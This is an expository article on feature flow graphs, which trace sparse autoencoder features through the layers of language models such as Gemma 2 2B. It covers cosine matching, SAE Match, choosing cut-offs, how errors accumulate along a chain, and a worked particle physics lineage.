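# Feature flow graphs: linking sparse autoencoder features through the layers of a transformer

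## Sparse features, layers and the problem of following a concept

A feature flow graph is a diagram of how a concept passes through the layers of a language model. Its nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as particle physics or wedding ceremonies. Its links join each feature to the ones it most resembles a step earlier in the network. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) proposed the graphs in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, both to trace where a feature comes from and to guide changes to what the model writes. The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations.

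Feature flow graphs link two features when they point in nearly the same direction. The value of the graphs depends mostly on whether that similarity also predicts what happens when someone removes or amplifies one of the linked features. Following the evidence takes some background on how transformers store information and how researchers extract features from them.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 2 2B, the small open Google model on which Laptev and colleagues ran their main experiments, the vector has 2,304 entries and passes through 26 layers, according to the Gemma Team's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Each layer contains two modules. The attention block moves information between token positions, and the MLP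 block (short for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position by itself. Neither module overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

$$R_L = R_{L-1} + A_L + M_L$$

Here $R_{L-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $L$, $A_L$ is the attention output, $M_L$ is the MLP output and $R_L$ is the vector that leaves. Gemma 2 rescales the input and output of every module, so $A_L$ and $M_L$ are the rescaled outputs. Applying the equation layer by layer shows that $R_L$ is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of every module up to and including layer $L$, a running total called the residual stream.

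*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and every module reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. Suppose the MLP block at layer 3 adds 4 units along some direction $v$. If no later module writes along $v$, a module at layer 20 that projects the stream onto $v$ still gets those 4 units. Multiplying the output weights of an early module by the input weights of a later one shows how strongly the later one reads what the early one wrote. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights.

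Information stays in the residual stream until a module removes it, and some modules probably do. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that the neuron reads a direction and writes its negative. *Talking Heads*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, gives more direct evidence that layers communicate through the stream. It traced a mechanism in two language models and found that they write features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read.

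### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 2,304 dimensions can hold at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as directions that are only nearly perpendicular and so overlap somewhat.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in networks small enough to visualise. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored more of them, no longer at right angles.

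Sparsity lets a network pack in more features than it has dimensions. For example, five feature directions spaced evenly around a circle sit 72 degrees apart. Activating one feature by 1 unit produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand removes the rest. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active at once, its false reading doubles to 0.62 and is still positive after the subtraction. Sparse features are rarely active together, so this error is uncommon.

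Superposition makes a model hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Single entries of the residual stream are no easier to interpret, since rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Finding the meaningful directions therefore requires another method.

### Sparse autoencoders

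A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, is a small network that learns such directions from a large collection of the model's activation vectors. It turns a vector $h$ of $d$ entries into a much longer list $z$ of $D$ feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

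The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training minimises the squared error between $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ while keeping the number of active features low. It uses no concept labels, so people or other language models describe the features afterwards, usually by looking at the text that activates them.

The function $\sigma$ decides which features count as active, and two versions of it are common in work on flow graphs. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced SAEs that use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta$. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. If three features have raw values of 0.4, 1.5 and 3.0 and each has a threshold of 2, a plain ReLU would keep all three, including the two weak ones that are probably noise. Subtracting 2 from every value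 before applying ReLU would remove the noise but also shrink the real signal from 3.0 to 1.0. JumpReLU returns 0, 0 and 3.0.

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with $k = 2$ the same three features give 0, 1.5 and 3.0. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied it to language models at scale. TopK fixes the number of active features in advance, which makes training simpler, but a feature can be set to zero merely because others are stronger.

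No SAE captures everything in a model's activations. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. The difference between $h$ and $\hat{h}$ therefore contains information the model uses, so a graph whose nodes are SAE features leaves that information out.

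### Directions, and what one can do with them

Every feature has two directions. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which detects the feature, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature fires. To compare directions, researchers mostly use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

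Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In two dimensions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ both have length 1, so their cosine is their dot product, 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, random vectors typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so 0.6 would be remarkable. Even the highest cosine among 16,384 random candidates would be only about 0.08. Learned directions are not random, though, so these numbers are only a rough baseline.

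Now let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the decoder directions of two features, active at strengths 3 and 5. The activation vector is $3d_1 + 5d_2 = (6, 4)$. Projecting it onto $d_1$ gives 6, twice the first feature's true strength, because the second feature also contributes to the projection. An encoder direction of $(1, -0.75)$ gives the correct value, $6 - 3 = 3$, because it is orthogonal to $d_2$. This orthogonality also reduces its cosine with $d_1$, its own decoder direction, to 0.8. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, note more generally that a detector is shaped partly by what it has to ignore, which is why they and many others treat the decoder direction as the feature's representation.

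Comparing decoder directions captures what features write but can miss what they respond to. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of encoder and decoder directions and checks how each lines up with the model's vocabulary. In Gemma 2, the two directions agree closely and gave similar results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results differed. Many early-layer features had encoders that clearly matched particular input tokens, but almost none had decoders that matched a coherent group of output tokens. The pattern reversed in late layers.

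Ablation means removing a feature's contribution during a forward pass, the run in which the model processes a text. Laptev and colleagues write it as a special case of rescaling. For a feature with activation $a$ and decoder direction $v$:

$$h \leftarrow h + (r - 1)\,a\,v$$

Setting $r = 0$ subtracts the feature's whole contribution. In the example, ablating the second feature turns $(6, 4)$ into $(6, 4) - 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 0)$. Ablating the first instead leaves $(3, 4)$, which still has a component of 3 along $d_1$, all of it from the second feature. Ablation therefore removes only the contribution the SAE assigns to one feature, and anything else along the same direction remains available to later layers.

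Steering moves the vector in a direction the experimenter chooses while the model generates text. The experimenter can rescale a feature with $r$ above 1. For example, doubling the first feature moves $(6, 4)$ to $(9, 4)$. The experimenter can also add a fixed amount $s$ of the decoder direction, whether or not the feature was active. With $s = 4$, the vector becomes $(10, 4)$. Jørgensen and Hansen instead clamp the activation to a chosen value and add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that nothing else in the vector changes.

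Researchers disagree about how well steering with SAE features works. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of steering methods, SAEs did worse than several simple baselines. Jørgensen and Hansen got much better results on the same benchmark after using labelled Stack Exchange posts to help choose features and tuning the steering strength for each one. Their SAEs came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still did worse than prompting the model. Success evidently depends a good deal on picking the right features.

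### The public dictionaries

Training an SAE for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so most of the research relies on two public sets of SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 400 for Google's Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) provides 256 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Gemma Scope (Gemma 2 2B) | Llama Scope (Llama 3.1 8B) |
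|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 4,096 |
| Features per dictionary, at every layer | 16,384 or 65,536 | 32K or 128K |
| Positions in each layer | Attention, MLP, residual stream | Attention, MLP, residual stream |
| Activation function | JumpReLU | TopK in training, then JumpReLU |

Both sets also include transcoders, relatives of the SAE that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

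Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries describe the output of the attention heads before the final matrix maps it into the residual stream. At that point the vector has 2,048 entries (8 heads of 256 each), while residual stream vectors have 2,304, so a flow graph can't compare the two by cosine similarity. Laptev and colleagues therefore trained their own attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on the output after that matrix, and used Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the MLP blocks and the residual stream. They used Llama Scope for a partial check on a second model.

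Google has since released Gemma Scope 2. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Following one concept

Gemma 2 2B has three dictionaries of 16,384 features at each of its 26 layers, or about 1.28 million features in total, and nothing in the files links the features of one dictionary to those of another. Each dictionary starts from its own random weights and learns from activations at only one position, so the numbering is arbitrary. For example, the description of feature 14548 in the residual stream at layer 24 on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, mentions particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model. Its closest counterpart at layer 23 is feature 9592. The two may well carry the same concept, but a researcher could not tell from either dictionary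 alone.

Since each layer only adds to the stream, neighbouring dictionaries should find many of the same directions, but they may divide them up differently. SAEs are prone to feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small dictionary breaks into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, and something similar could happen between layers. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they listed matching persistent features across adjacent layers among the open problems they hoped it would help with.

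Laptev and colleagues pair features by the cosine between their decoder directions and chain the pairs into a lineage. If the chain is right, it should show roughly where a concept enters the network and which attention or MLP blocks add to it or alter it. It should also help with steering. To stop a model from writing about particle physics, for example, someone could make small adjustments to the related features at many layers, which Laptev and colleagues argue should disturb the model less than one large adjustment.

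All of this assumes that the earlier feature in a pair helps cause the later one to fire, which similar directions do not guarantee. If we subtract feature 9592 from the residual stream at layer 23, the attention block at layer 24 may bring the same concept back from another token, or the MLP block may rebuild it from information that 9592 did not carry.

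## How a flow graph is built from decoder weights

Laptev and colleagues build a flow graph backwards from one feature. They compare the feature's decoder direction with every direction in the dictionaries immediately before it and keep the closest match in each. This requires only the decoder weights, whereas methods that match features by correlating their activations must first run the model over a large amount of text.

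### Three scores for each feature

Suppose the feature belongs to the residual stream dictionary at layer $L$ and has a decoder direction $f$ of length 1. The vector $R_L$ is the sum of $R_{L-1}$, $A_L$ and $M_L$, so whatever put $f$ into the stream arrived through at least one of those three terms. Each term has its own dictionary. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between $f$ and every decoder direction in the dictionary for $R_{L-1}$. The highest value is the score $s^{(R)}$, and the feature that achieves it is the residual predecessor.
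2. Do the same with the MLP dictionary at layer $L$ to get $s^{(M)}$ and an MLP predecessor.
3. Do the same with the attention dictionary at layer $L$ to get $s^{(A)}$ and an attention predecessor.
4. Move to the residual predecessor, treat it as the new target at layer $L-1$, and repeat down to layer 0.
5. Drop the links whose scores fall below a cut-off.

In symbols, with $d_k^{(P)}$ for the $k$-th decoder direction of dictionary $P$:

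$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, M, A\}$$

Lieberum and colleagues kept every decoder direction at length 1 while training Gemma Scope, so the dot product of two directions equals their cosine similarity. With 16,384 features in each of three dictionaries, tracing one feature back a step takes 49,152 dot products, which takes very little compute.

Laptev and colleagues read the three scores together:

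| Reading | $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Likely history of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | High | Both low | It was already in the stream and passed through the layer |
| Processed | High | At least one high | It was already there, and a module added to it or changed it |
| Newborn | Low | At least one high | A module created it at this layer |
| Unexplained | Low | Both low | No single earlier direction resembles it |

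These readings are guesses about a mechanism, and Laptev and colleagues hedge them with "likely" and "may be". A high $s^{(M)}$ means that the MLP dictionary contains a direction close to $f$, but not that the MLP block wrote along that direction on any particular text.

An unexplained feature may still come from other features. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that two features can jointly produce a target even if each has a low cosine with it. If a direction is an equal mix of $n$ perpendicular contributions, its cosine with each of them is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four contributions and 0.25 for sixteen.

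The scores also don't detect when a module removes a concept. The module does this by writing the opposite of the concept's direction, which gives a cosine similarity near −1, and taking the maximum discards negative values.

### A worked example

The table below illustrates the procedure with three-dimensional vectors and two features in each dictionary. The target is $t = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ in the residual stream after layer 2. The first hop goes back to the residual stream after layer 1, and the second goes back to the stream before layer 1, written $R_0$.

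| Current feature | Dictionary | Decoder directions | Cosines | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$ | $R_1$ | $p = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$; $q = (0.28, 0.96, 0)$ | 0.96; 0.58 | $s^{(R)} = 0.96$ |
| | $M_2$ | $(0.96, 0, 0.28)$; $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | 0.22; −0.36 | $s^{(M)} = 0.22$ |
| | $A_2$ | $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$; $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$ | 0.17; −0.64 | $s^{(A)} = 0.17$ |
| $p = (0, 0.8, 0.6)$ | $R_0$ | $u = (0, 1, 0)$; $(1, 0, 0)$ | 0.80; 0 | $s^{(R)} = 0.80$ |
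| | $M_1$ | $m = (0, 0, 1)$; $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$ | 0.60; −0.48 | $s^{(M)} = 0.60$ |
| | $A_1$ | $(0.96, 0, 0.28)$; $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ | 0.17; −0.64 | $s^{(A)} = 0.17$ |

At layer 2, only the residual score is high, so $t$ counts as translated from $p$. At layer 1, both the residual and the MLP scores are high, so $p$ counts as processed. This label fits because if the stream enters layer 1 with 4 units along $u$ and the MLP block adds 3 units along $m$, the result is $(0, 4, 3)$, which is 5 units along $p$.

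The lineage of $t$ is therefore $u \to p \to t$, with $m$ attached at layer 1. The particle physics graph has the same shape, a single chain of residual features with MLP features attached at some layers. The procedure does not trace $m$ back to the inputs the MLP block used to produce it.

A gap in a dictionary can make an existing feature look newborn. If $u$ were missing from $R_0$, the best residual match for $p$ would be $(1, 0, 0)$, with a cosine of 0, and $p$ would count as newborn even if the stream still contained 4 units along $u$.

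### Looking backward and looking forward

Laptev and colleagues match backward because they mostly want to know where a feature came from. Matching forward, from an earlier feature to its closest successor, shows where the earlier feature goes but is less useful for spotting new features. In one of their steering experiments, they start from features at layer 12 and extend the graph in both directions.

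Matching features backward and forward can produce different links. In the example, the predecessor matched to $p$ is $u$, but the closest direction to $u$ in $R_1$ is $q$, with a cosine of 0.96 compared with 0.80 for $p$. A graph built forward from $u$ would go to $q$ and might never reach $t$.

With backward matching, several later features can have the same predecessor, so the graph can show one broad feature splitting into narrower ones. If two earlier features merge into one, however, the graph records only the closer one. Laptev and colleagues define a version that keeps the best $k$ matches, which would let the graph show merging, but they concentrate on $k = 1$.

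A stricter rule keeps a link only when each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares dictionaries from language models before and after pruning, uses these mutual nearest neighbours as its main measure because it is the most conservative of the three considered. In the toy graph, the rule would keep the link between $t$ and $p$ but drop the link between $p$ and $u$, which explains where $p$ came from.

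### Why the dictionaries must share a space

The cosine similarity between two decoder directions is meaningful only if both are in the same vector space with the same axes. Directions in the residual stream and in attention and MLP outputs meet this condition because each block adds its output directly to the stream. For example, the third entry of an MLP output is added to the third entry of the stream at every layer.

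Comparing two features by cosine requires their vectors to share the same axes as well as the same length. Two separately trained models could both use vectors of 2,304 entries, but their axes would be unrelated, so cosines between their features would be meaningless.

The decoder vectors in Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries have the wrong length for this comparison, so Laptev and colleagues trained a replacement dictionary for every layer, following the Gemma Scope recipe. In principle, one could instead multiply the existing directions by the attention block's output matrix and the fixed gains of the normalisation that follows, which would give directions in the right space without any training. But features that describe the head outputs sparsely may not describe the final attention output as well, since the matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others almost to zero.

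Laptev and colleagues suspected that they hadn't trained the replacements well enough, because attention predecessors were much rarer in Gemma 2 2B than with the Llama Scope dictionaries. A low $s^{(A)}$ in their Gemma graphs is therefore weak evidence that attention contributed nothing.

Even within the residual stream, matches may get worse as layers get farther apart. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) argue that decoder directions are a poor guide across many layers, because each dictionary learns to reconstruct its own layer's activations, which are similar at neighbouring layers but can differ a lot at distant ones. Laptev and colleagues agree that direct matching over a long range is difficult, so they match features between nearby layers and chain the matches.

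### How high is a high cosine?

Laptev and colleagues say that "high" and "low" should have different thresholds at each layer, but in practice they used a few fixed numbers. For the steering experiment that starts at layer 12, they cut the graph wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5 and dropped module features below 0.15. When they listed the features of the particle physics graph, they dropped MLP features below 0.25.

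The square of each cosine is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other.

| Cut-off | Where it applies | Angle | Share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Main cut-off in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | 46° | 49% |
| 0.5 | Residual links, steering experiment | 60° | 25% |
| 0.25 | MLP features, particle physics graph | 76° | 6% |
| 0.15 | Module features, steering experiment | 81° | 2% |

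A residual link that barely passes the 0.5 threshold leaves three quarters of the later feature's squared length unexplained. Droste and colleagues use 0.4 and 0.7 as reference points, so 0.5 is within the usual range but towards the lenient end.

The choice greatly affects how long a lineage looks. Two residual links in the particle physics graph score only 0.3 and 0.48, so with the cut-off of 0.5, the lineage of feature 14548 would end at layer 17 instead of continuing to layer 0.

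One way to judge a cut-off is to compare it with the best match expected between two unrelated dictionaries. The following estimate is calculated from standard results and does not come from any of the flow graph papers. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) shows that the angle $\theta$ between two random directions in $p$ dimensions has a density proportional to $(\sin\theta)^{p-2}$. For large $p$, the cosine of this angle is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{p}$.

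In the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, $p = 2{,}304$, so the standard deviation is $1/48$, or about 0.021. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution usually lies about 4 standard deviations above the mean. A feature's best match by pure chance would therefore have a cosine of

$$\frac{4}{48} \approx 0.083$$

Repeating the search for every feature in a dictionary covers about 268 million pairs, and the best of those would reach only about 0.12. By this standard, all the cut-offs look safe, including 0.15.

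Real decoder directions are less evenly spread than random ones, though. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and features for related concepts tend to cluster. Both effects raise the cosine that unrelated features can reach. If the directions were spread evenly over about 700 dimensions instead of 2,304, the best chance match would be 0.15, and over about 250 dimensions it would be 0.25. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for Gemma, but they suggest that the module cut-offs are much closer to the best chance match than the residual cut-off is. A better baseline would use random directions with the same covariance as the real dictionary, computed separately for each layer.

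### The one-to-one alternative

The flow graph grew out of an earlier method called SAE Match, by Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*. Balagansky and Gavrilov later co-wrote the flow graph paper. SAE Match makes a stronger assumption than the flow graph does: neighbouring layers contain largely the same features in a different order. Every feature in layer $A$ therefore gets exactly one partner in layer $B$, and no two features can share a partner. In its simplest form, using decoder directions only, the method looks for the permutation $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance:

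$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i \left\| d_i^{(A)} - d_{\pi(i)}^{(B)} \right\|^2$$

This is a linear assignment problem, like giving each worker a different job at the lowest total cost, and standard solvers exist for it. For directions of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so the best permutation has the highest total cosine.

A permutation differs from the flow graph's rule when two features have the same best match. Suppose feature $a$ has cosines of 0.9 with $x$ and 0.7 with $y$, while feature $b$ has 0.8 with $x$ and 0.1 with $y$. The flow graph's rule matches both to $x$. A permutation has to match them to different features. It pairs $a$ with $y$ and $b$ with $x$ because those cosines add up to 1.5, while the alternative adds up to only 1.0, even though $a$ and $x$ have the highest cosine of any pair.

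Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the two rules on SAEs trained from different random starting points. Among the features that the one-to-one solver had paired consistently, most had about the same cosine under either rule. Those that had a higher cosine under free choice had picked a partner that was already taken. These SAEs all came from one position in the model. A flow graph links successive layers, where a feature may well split, so the two rules could differ more there.

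Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features have no one-to-one match and suggest exploring more flexible methods. One such method matches each feature to its closest counterpart, even if another feature is already matched to it.

### Folding the thresholds into the weights

SAE Match also has to deal with scale. The residual stream's vectors grow longer through the network, but decoder directions all have length 1, so the growth shows up in the activations and in the JumpReLU thresholds $\theta$. Balagansky and colleagues move it into the weights by a step they call parameter folding. For a feature with encoder direction $e_i$, encoder bias $b_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$:

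$$e_i' = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\theta_i}, \qquad d_i' = \theta_i d_i, \qquad \theta_i' = 1$$

Folding the threshold into the decoder weights doesn't change the SAE's output. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2 and an activation of 3 contributes $3d_i$ before folding, where $d_i$ is its unit-length decoder vector. After folding, its activation is 1.5 and its decoder vector is $2d_i$, so it still contributes $3d_i$.

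Folding changes which permutation the solver picks. The squared distance between two folded directions is $\theta_i^2 + \theta_j^2 - 2\theta_i\theta_j\cos$. Every permutation includes each feature exactly once, so the squared thresholds always add up to the same total. The solver therefore maximizes the sum of cosines weighted by $\theta_i\theta_j$, which gives priority to features with high thresholds. Folding doesn't affect matching by the highest cosine, because changing a vector's length doesn't change its angle to other vectors.

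Balagansky and colleagues tested folding on Gemma 2 2B. In about 1,600 comparisons of the descriptions of matched features, a language model rated folded matches as more similar than unfolded ones. Pairs with smaller distances were also more likely to have the same meaning. But hardly any matches in the first layers counted as the same, and the results improved only after about layer 10.

They blame much of this on their dictionaries, which averaged 141 active features per token at layer 2 but only 59 at layer 3, so one-to-one matching was bound to fail for many features. Matching improved when they used dictionaries with more even sparsity. Early features may also be harder to describe, which would make comparing their descriptions less reliable. A lineage that continues to layer 0 passes through the layers where matching works worst.

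### Which rule carries activations better?

Laptev and colleagues compared the two rules directly, using the residual stream dictionaries after layers 14 and 15. They encoded the vector at layer 14 with its own SAE, moved each active feature's value to its match at layer 15, and decoded the result with the layer 15 SAE. This gives a prediction $\hat{h}$ of the layer 15 vector $h$ without running the layer. They scored the prediction by explained variance:

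$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h - \hat{h})}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

Matching each feature to the one with the highest cosine similarity worked best. It outperformed every version of the permutation, with or without folding, as well as variants that kept more than one match per feature or built the matches from other SAE weights, such as the encoder.

Folding had almost no effect on which permutation the solver found, except when the comparison included the encoder bias. It was useful mainly for moving activations between layers. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2 at layer 14 and its match has a threshold of 4 at layer 15. An activation of 3 is above the first threshold but below the second. Folding expresses it as 1.5 times the threshold, which corresponds to 6 at layer 15.

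Cao and colleagues found a similar ordering with a different measure. They sampled 100 feature pairs, had a language model describe the features, and counted how often it rated the two descriptions as similar. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2's residual stream, this happened for 66.2% of pairs matched by highest cosine and 55.6% of pairs matched by SAE Match. Between the MLP outputs of layers 12 and 13 in Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 20.4% and 17.2%. The error margins of about 2 points reflect only variation between repeated ratings of the same features. A figure near 60% could easily change by 5 points with a different sample of 100, so the gap in GPT-2 is suggestive and the one in Gemma is negligible.

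The low Gemma figures are weak evidence against flow graphs, because flow graphs never link one MLP output to the next. An MLP output contains only what that block adds, and there is no reason to expect the next block to add the same things again.

A more basic problem with using explained variance to test lineages is that most of the vector at layer 15 is the vector at layer 14, so any rule that preserves directions will predict it fairly well. In a similar experiment, Balagansky and colleagues included a baseline with no matching, which used the SAE's reconstruction of one layer to predict the next. SAE Match did worse than this baseline in the lower layers and only caught up in later ones. Cosine matching may be the better rule for pairing directions, but high explained variance doesn't show that the earlier feature causes the later one.

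### How far a chain can drift

A lineage consists of many hops, and small differences can add up. Cosines don't add, but angles do. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, works out the limits. If the first hop has cosine $a$ and the second has cosine $b$, the cosine $c$ between the two endpoints must satisfy

$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)} \;\le\; c \;\le\; ab + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

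If two hops each have a cosine of 0.9, the cosine between the endpoints can be anywhere from 0.62 to 1. The toy lineage has the lowest endpoint cosine its hops allow. Its hops of 0.96 and 0.80 turn the direction by 16 and 37 degrees in the same plane, so $u$ and $t$ are 53 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.6.

The next table extends this to longer chains and is again a calculation, not a published result. In the worst case, every hop turns the direction the same way. With independent drift, each hop turns it in a new random direction, and the cosines multiply.

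| Hops | 0.9 per hop, worst case | 0.9 per hop, independent drift | 0.5 per hop, worst case | 0.5 per hop, independent drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 | −1.00 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.23 | 0.66 | −1.00 | 0.06 |

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, so four hops can put the endpoints 103 degrees apart. At the cut-off of 0.5, four hops of independent drift bring the cosine between the endpoints below 0.083, the chance level for a best match. Even at 0.9 per hop, independent drift over the 25 hops from layer 25 to layer 0 would leave a cosine of only about 0.07.

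A concept might instead keep exactly the same direction throughout the model, with each dictionary learning that direction with its own random error. Neighbouring features could then have a cosine of 0.9, and so could features twenty layers apart, because the errors wouldn't accumulate. Independent drift could produce the same scores along the chain, but the cosine between the endpoints would be lower. Checking this takes one more dot product.

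Drift can reflect a real change in a feature's meaning. Laptev and colleagues chain short hops because they expect meaning to change through the model, and a chain can follow a direction that rotates gradually. But drift can also come from a wrong match at one hop, after which the chain follows an unrelated feature.

The evidence so far mostly favours direct matching when the aim is to find a feature with the same meaning. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, Balagansky and colleagues compared chained permutations with permutations computed directly between distant layers. The chained permutations worked adequately over short distances, especially in later layers, but diverged over longer ones. Matched features stayed noticeably similar for about five layers.

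Cao and colleagues ran the same comparison for matching by highest cosine similarity. The table shows the share of matches that their language model labeled similar.

| Layers | Direct match | Hop by hop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 residual stream, 5 and 11 | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-2 residual stream, 0 and 11 | 12.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 12 and 25 | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B MLP outputs, 0 and 25 | 8.4% | 4.4% |

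Chaining did worse in every case, though only slightly in the third. With SAE Match, chaining did worse in three of the four cases but better between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, by 11.2% to 6.6%. A lineage whose meaning really changes would also score badly on this test, because the judge compares only its first and last features. But between layers 5 and 11 of GPT-2, direct matching found a similar feature more than twice as often as chaining, so in a good share of cases a similar feature existed and chaining missed it.

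### What a perfect cosine would not guarantee

Two features whose decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 1 may still respond to different text. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that decoder similarity and activation similarity can vary independently, even for SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly.

The cosine similarity of two features' decoder vectors doesn't always reflect how often the features fire together. If two SAEs each store the same direction twice, once for English text and once for French, the English copy in the first and the French copy in the second have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. Two features with perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0 even if they always fire on the same tokens.

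The proof concerns two dictionaries trained at the same place in a model. A flow graph compares dictionaries at different places, and attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream between them, so its links have no stronger guarantee.

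## What individual flow graphs show when read by hand

Laptev and colleagues describe three flow graphs in detail, built from features for particle physics, London and weddings. They read the features' labels in layer order and look for points where the meaning changes. They chose these graphs because they found them interesting, so the examples can suggest a mechanism but can't show how common it is.

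The labels come from Neuronpedia, where a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, writes them from the tokens that activate each feature. Neuronpedia has no labels for the replacement attention dictionaries, so the readings cover only residual and MLP features.

### The particle physics graph

This graph starts from feature 14548 at layer 24 and extends back to layer 0 and forward to layer 25. The table shortens the labels.

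| Layer | Residual feature | MLP feature with a cosine of at least 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in family relationships | Punctuation and dialogue markers |
| 1 | Metaphor; scientific terms for variables | Astronomical phenomena |
| 2–3 | Survey data; study results and causes | None |
| 4 | Particle physics | None |
| 5 | Mathematical notation or scientific data | None |
| 6 | Dark matter detection | None |
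| 7 | Particle physics measurements | Datasets and statistical classification |
| 8–16 | Particle physics, including W and Z bosons (11) and quarks (12, 14) | None |
| 17 | Gauge bosons | Gauge theories |
| 18–19 | Particle physics terms and measurements | None |
| 20–24 | Particle physics, the Standard Model, fundamental physics | Mostly theoretical physics |
| 25 | Measurements and the Standard Model | None |

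Laptev and colleagues summarise layers 1 to 6 as experiments and abstract particle physics, which makes the layers sound more consistent than they are. Particle physics appears at layer 4, is replaced by mathematical notation at layer 5 and returns at layer 6 as dark matter. The family relationships at layer 0 have nothing to do with physics, so the chain probably no longer tracks the concept there.

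At layer 7, the new feature has a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature but only 0.3 with the dark matter feature before it. Laptev and colleagues call it a processed feature and suggest that the MLP block added a slightly new meaning to the existing one, perhaps replacing the vague theme of experimentation. But 0.3 is below the cut-off of 0.5 they use for steering, which would make the feature newborn. The squared cosines also support calling it newborn, since the MLP feature's direction accounts for 67% of the new feature's squared length and the dark matter feature's direction for only 9%.

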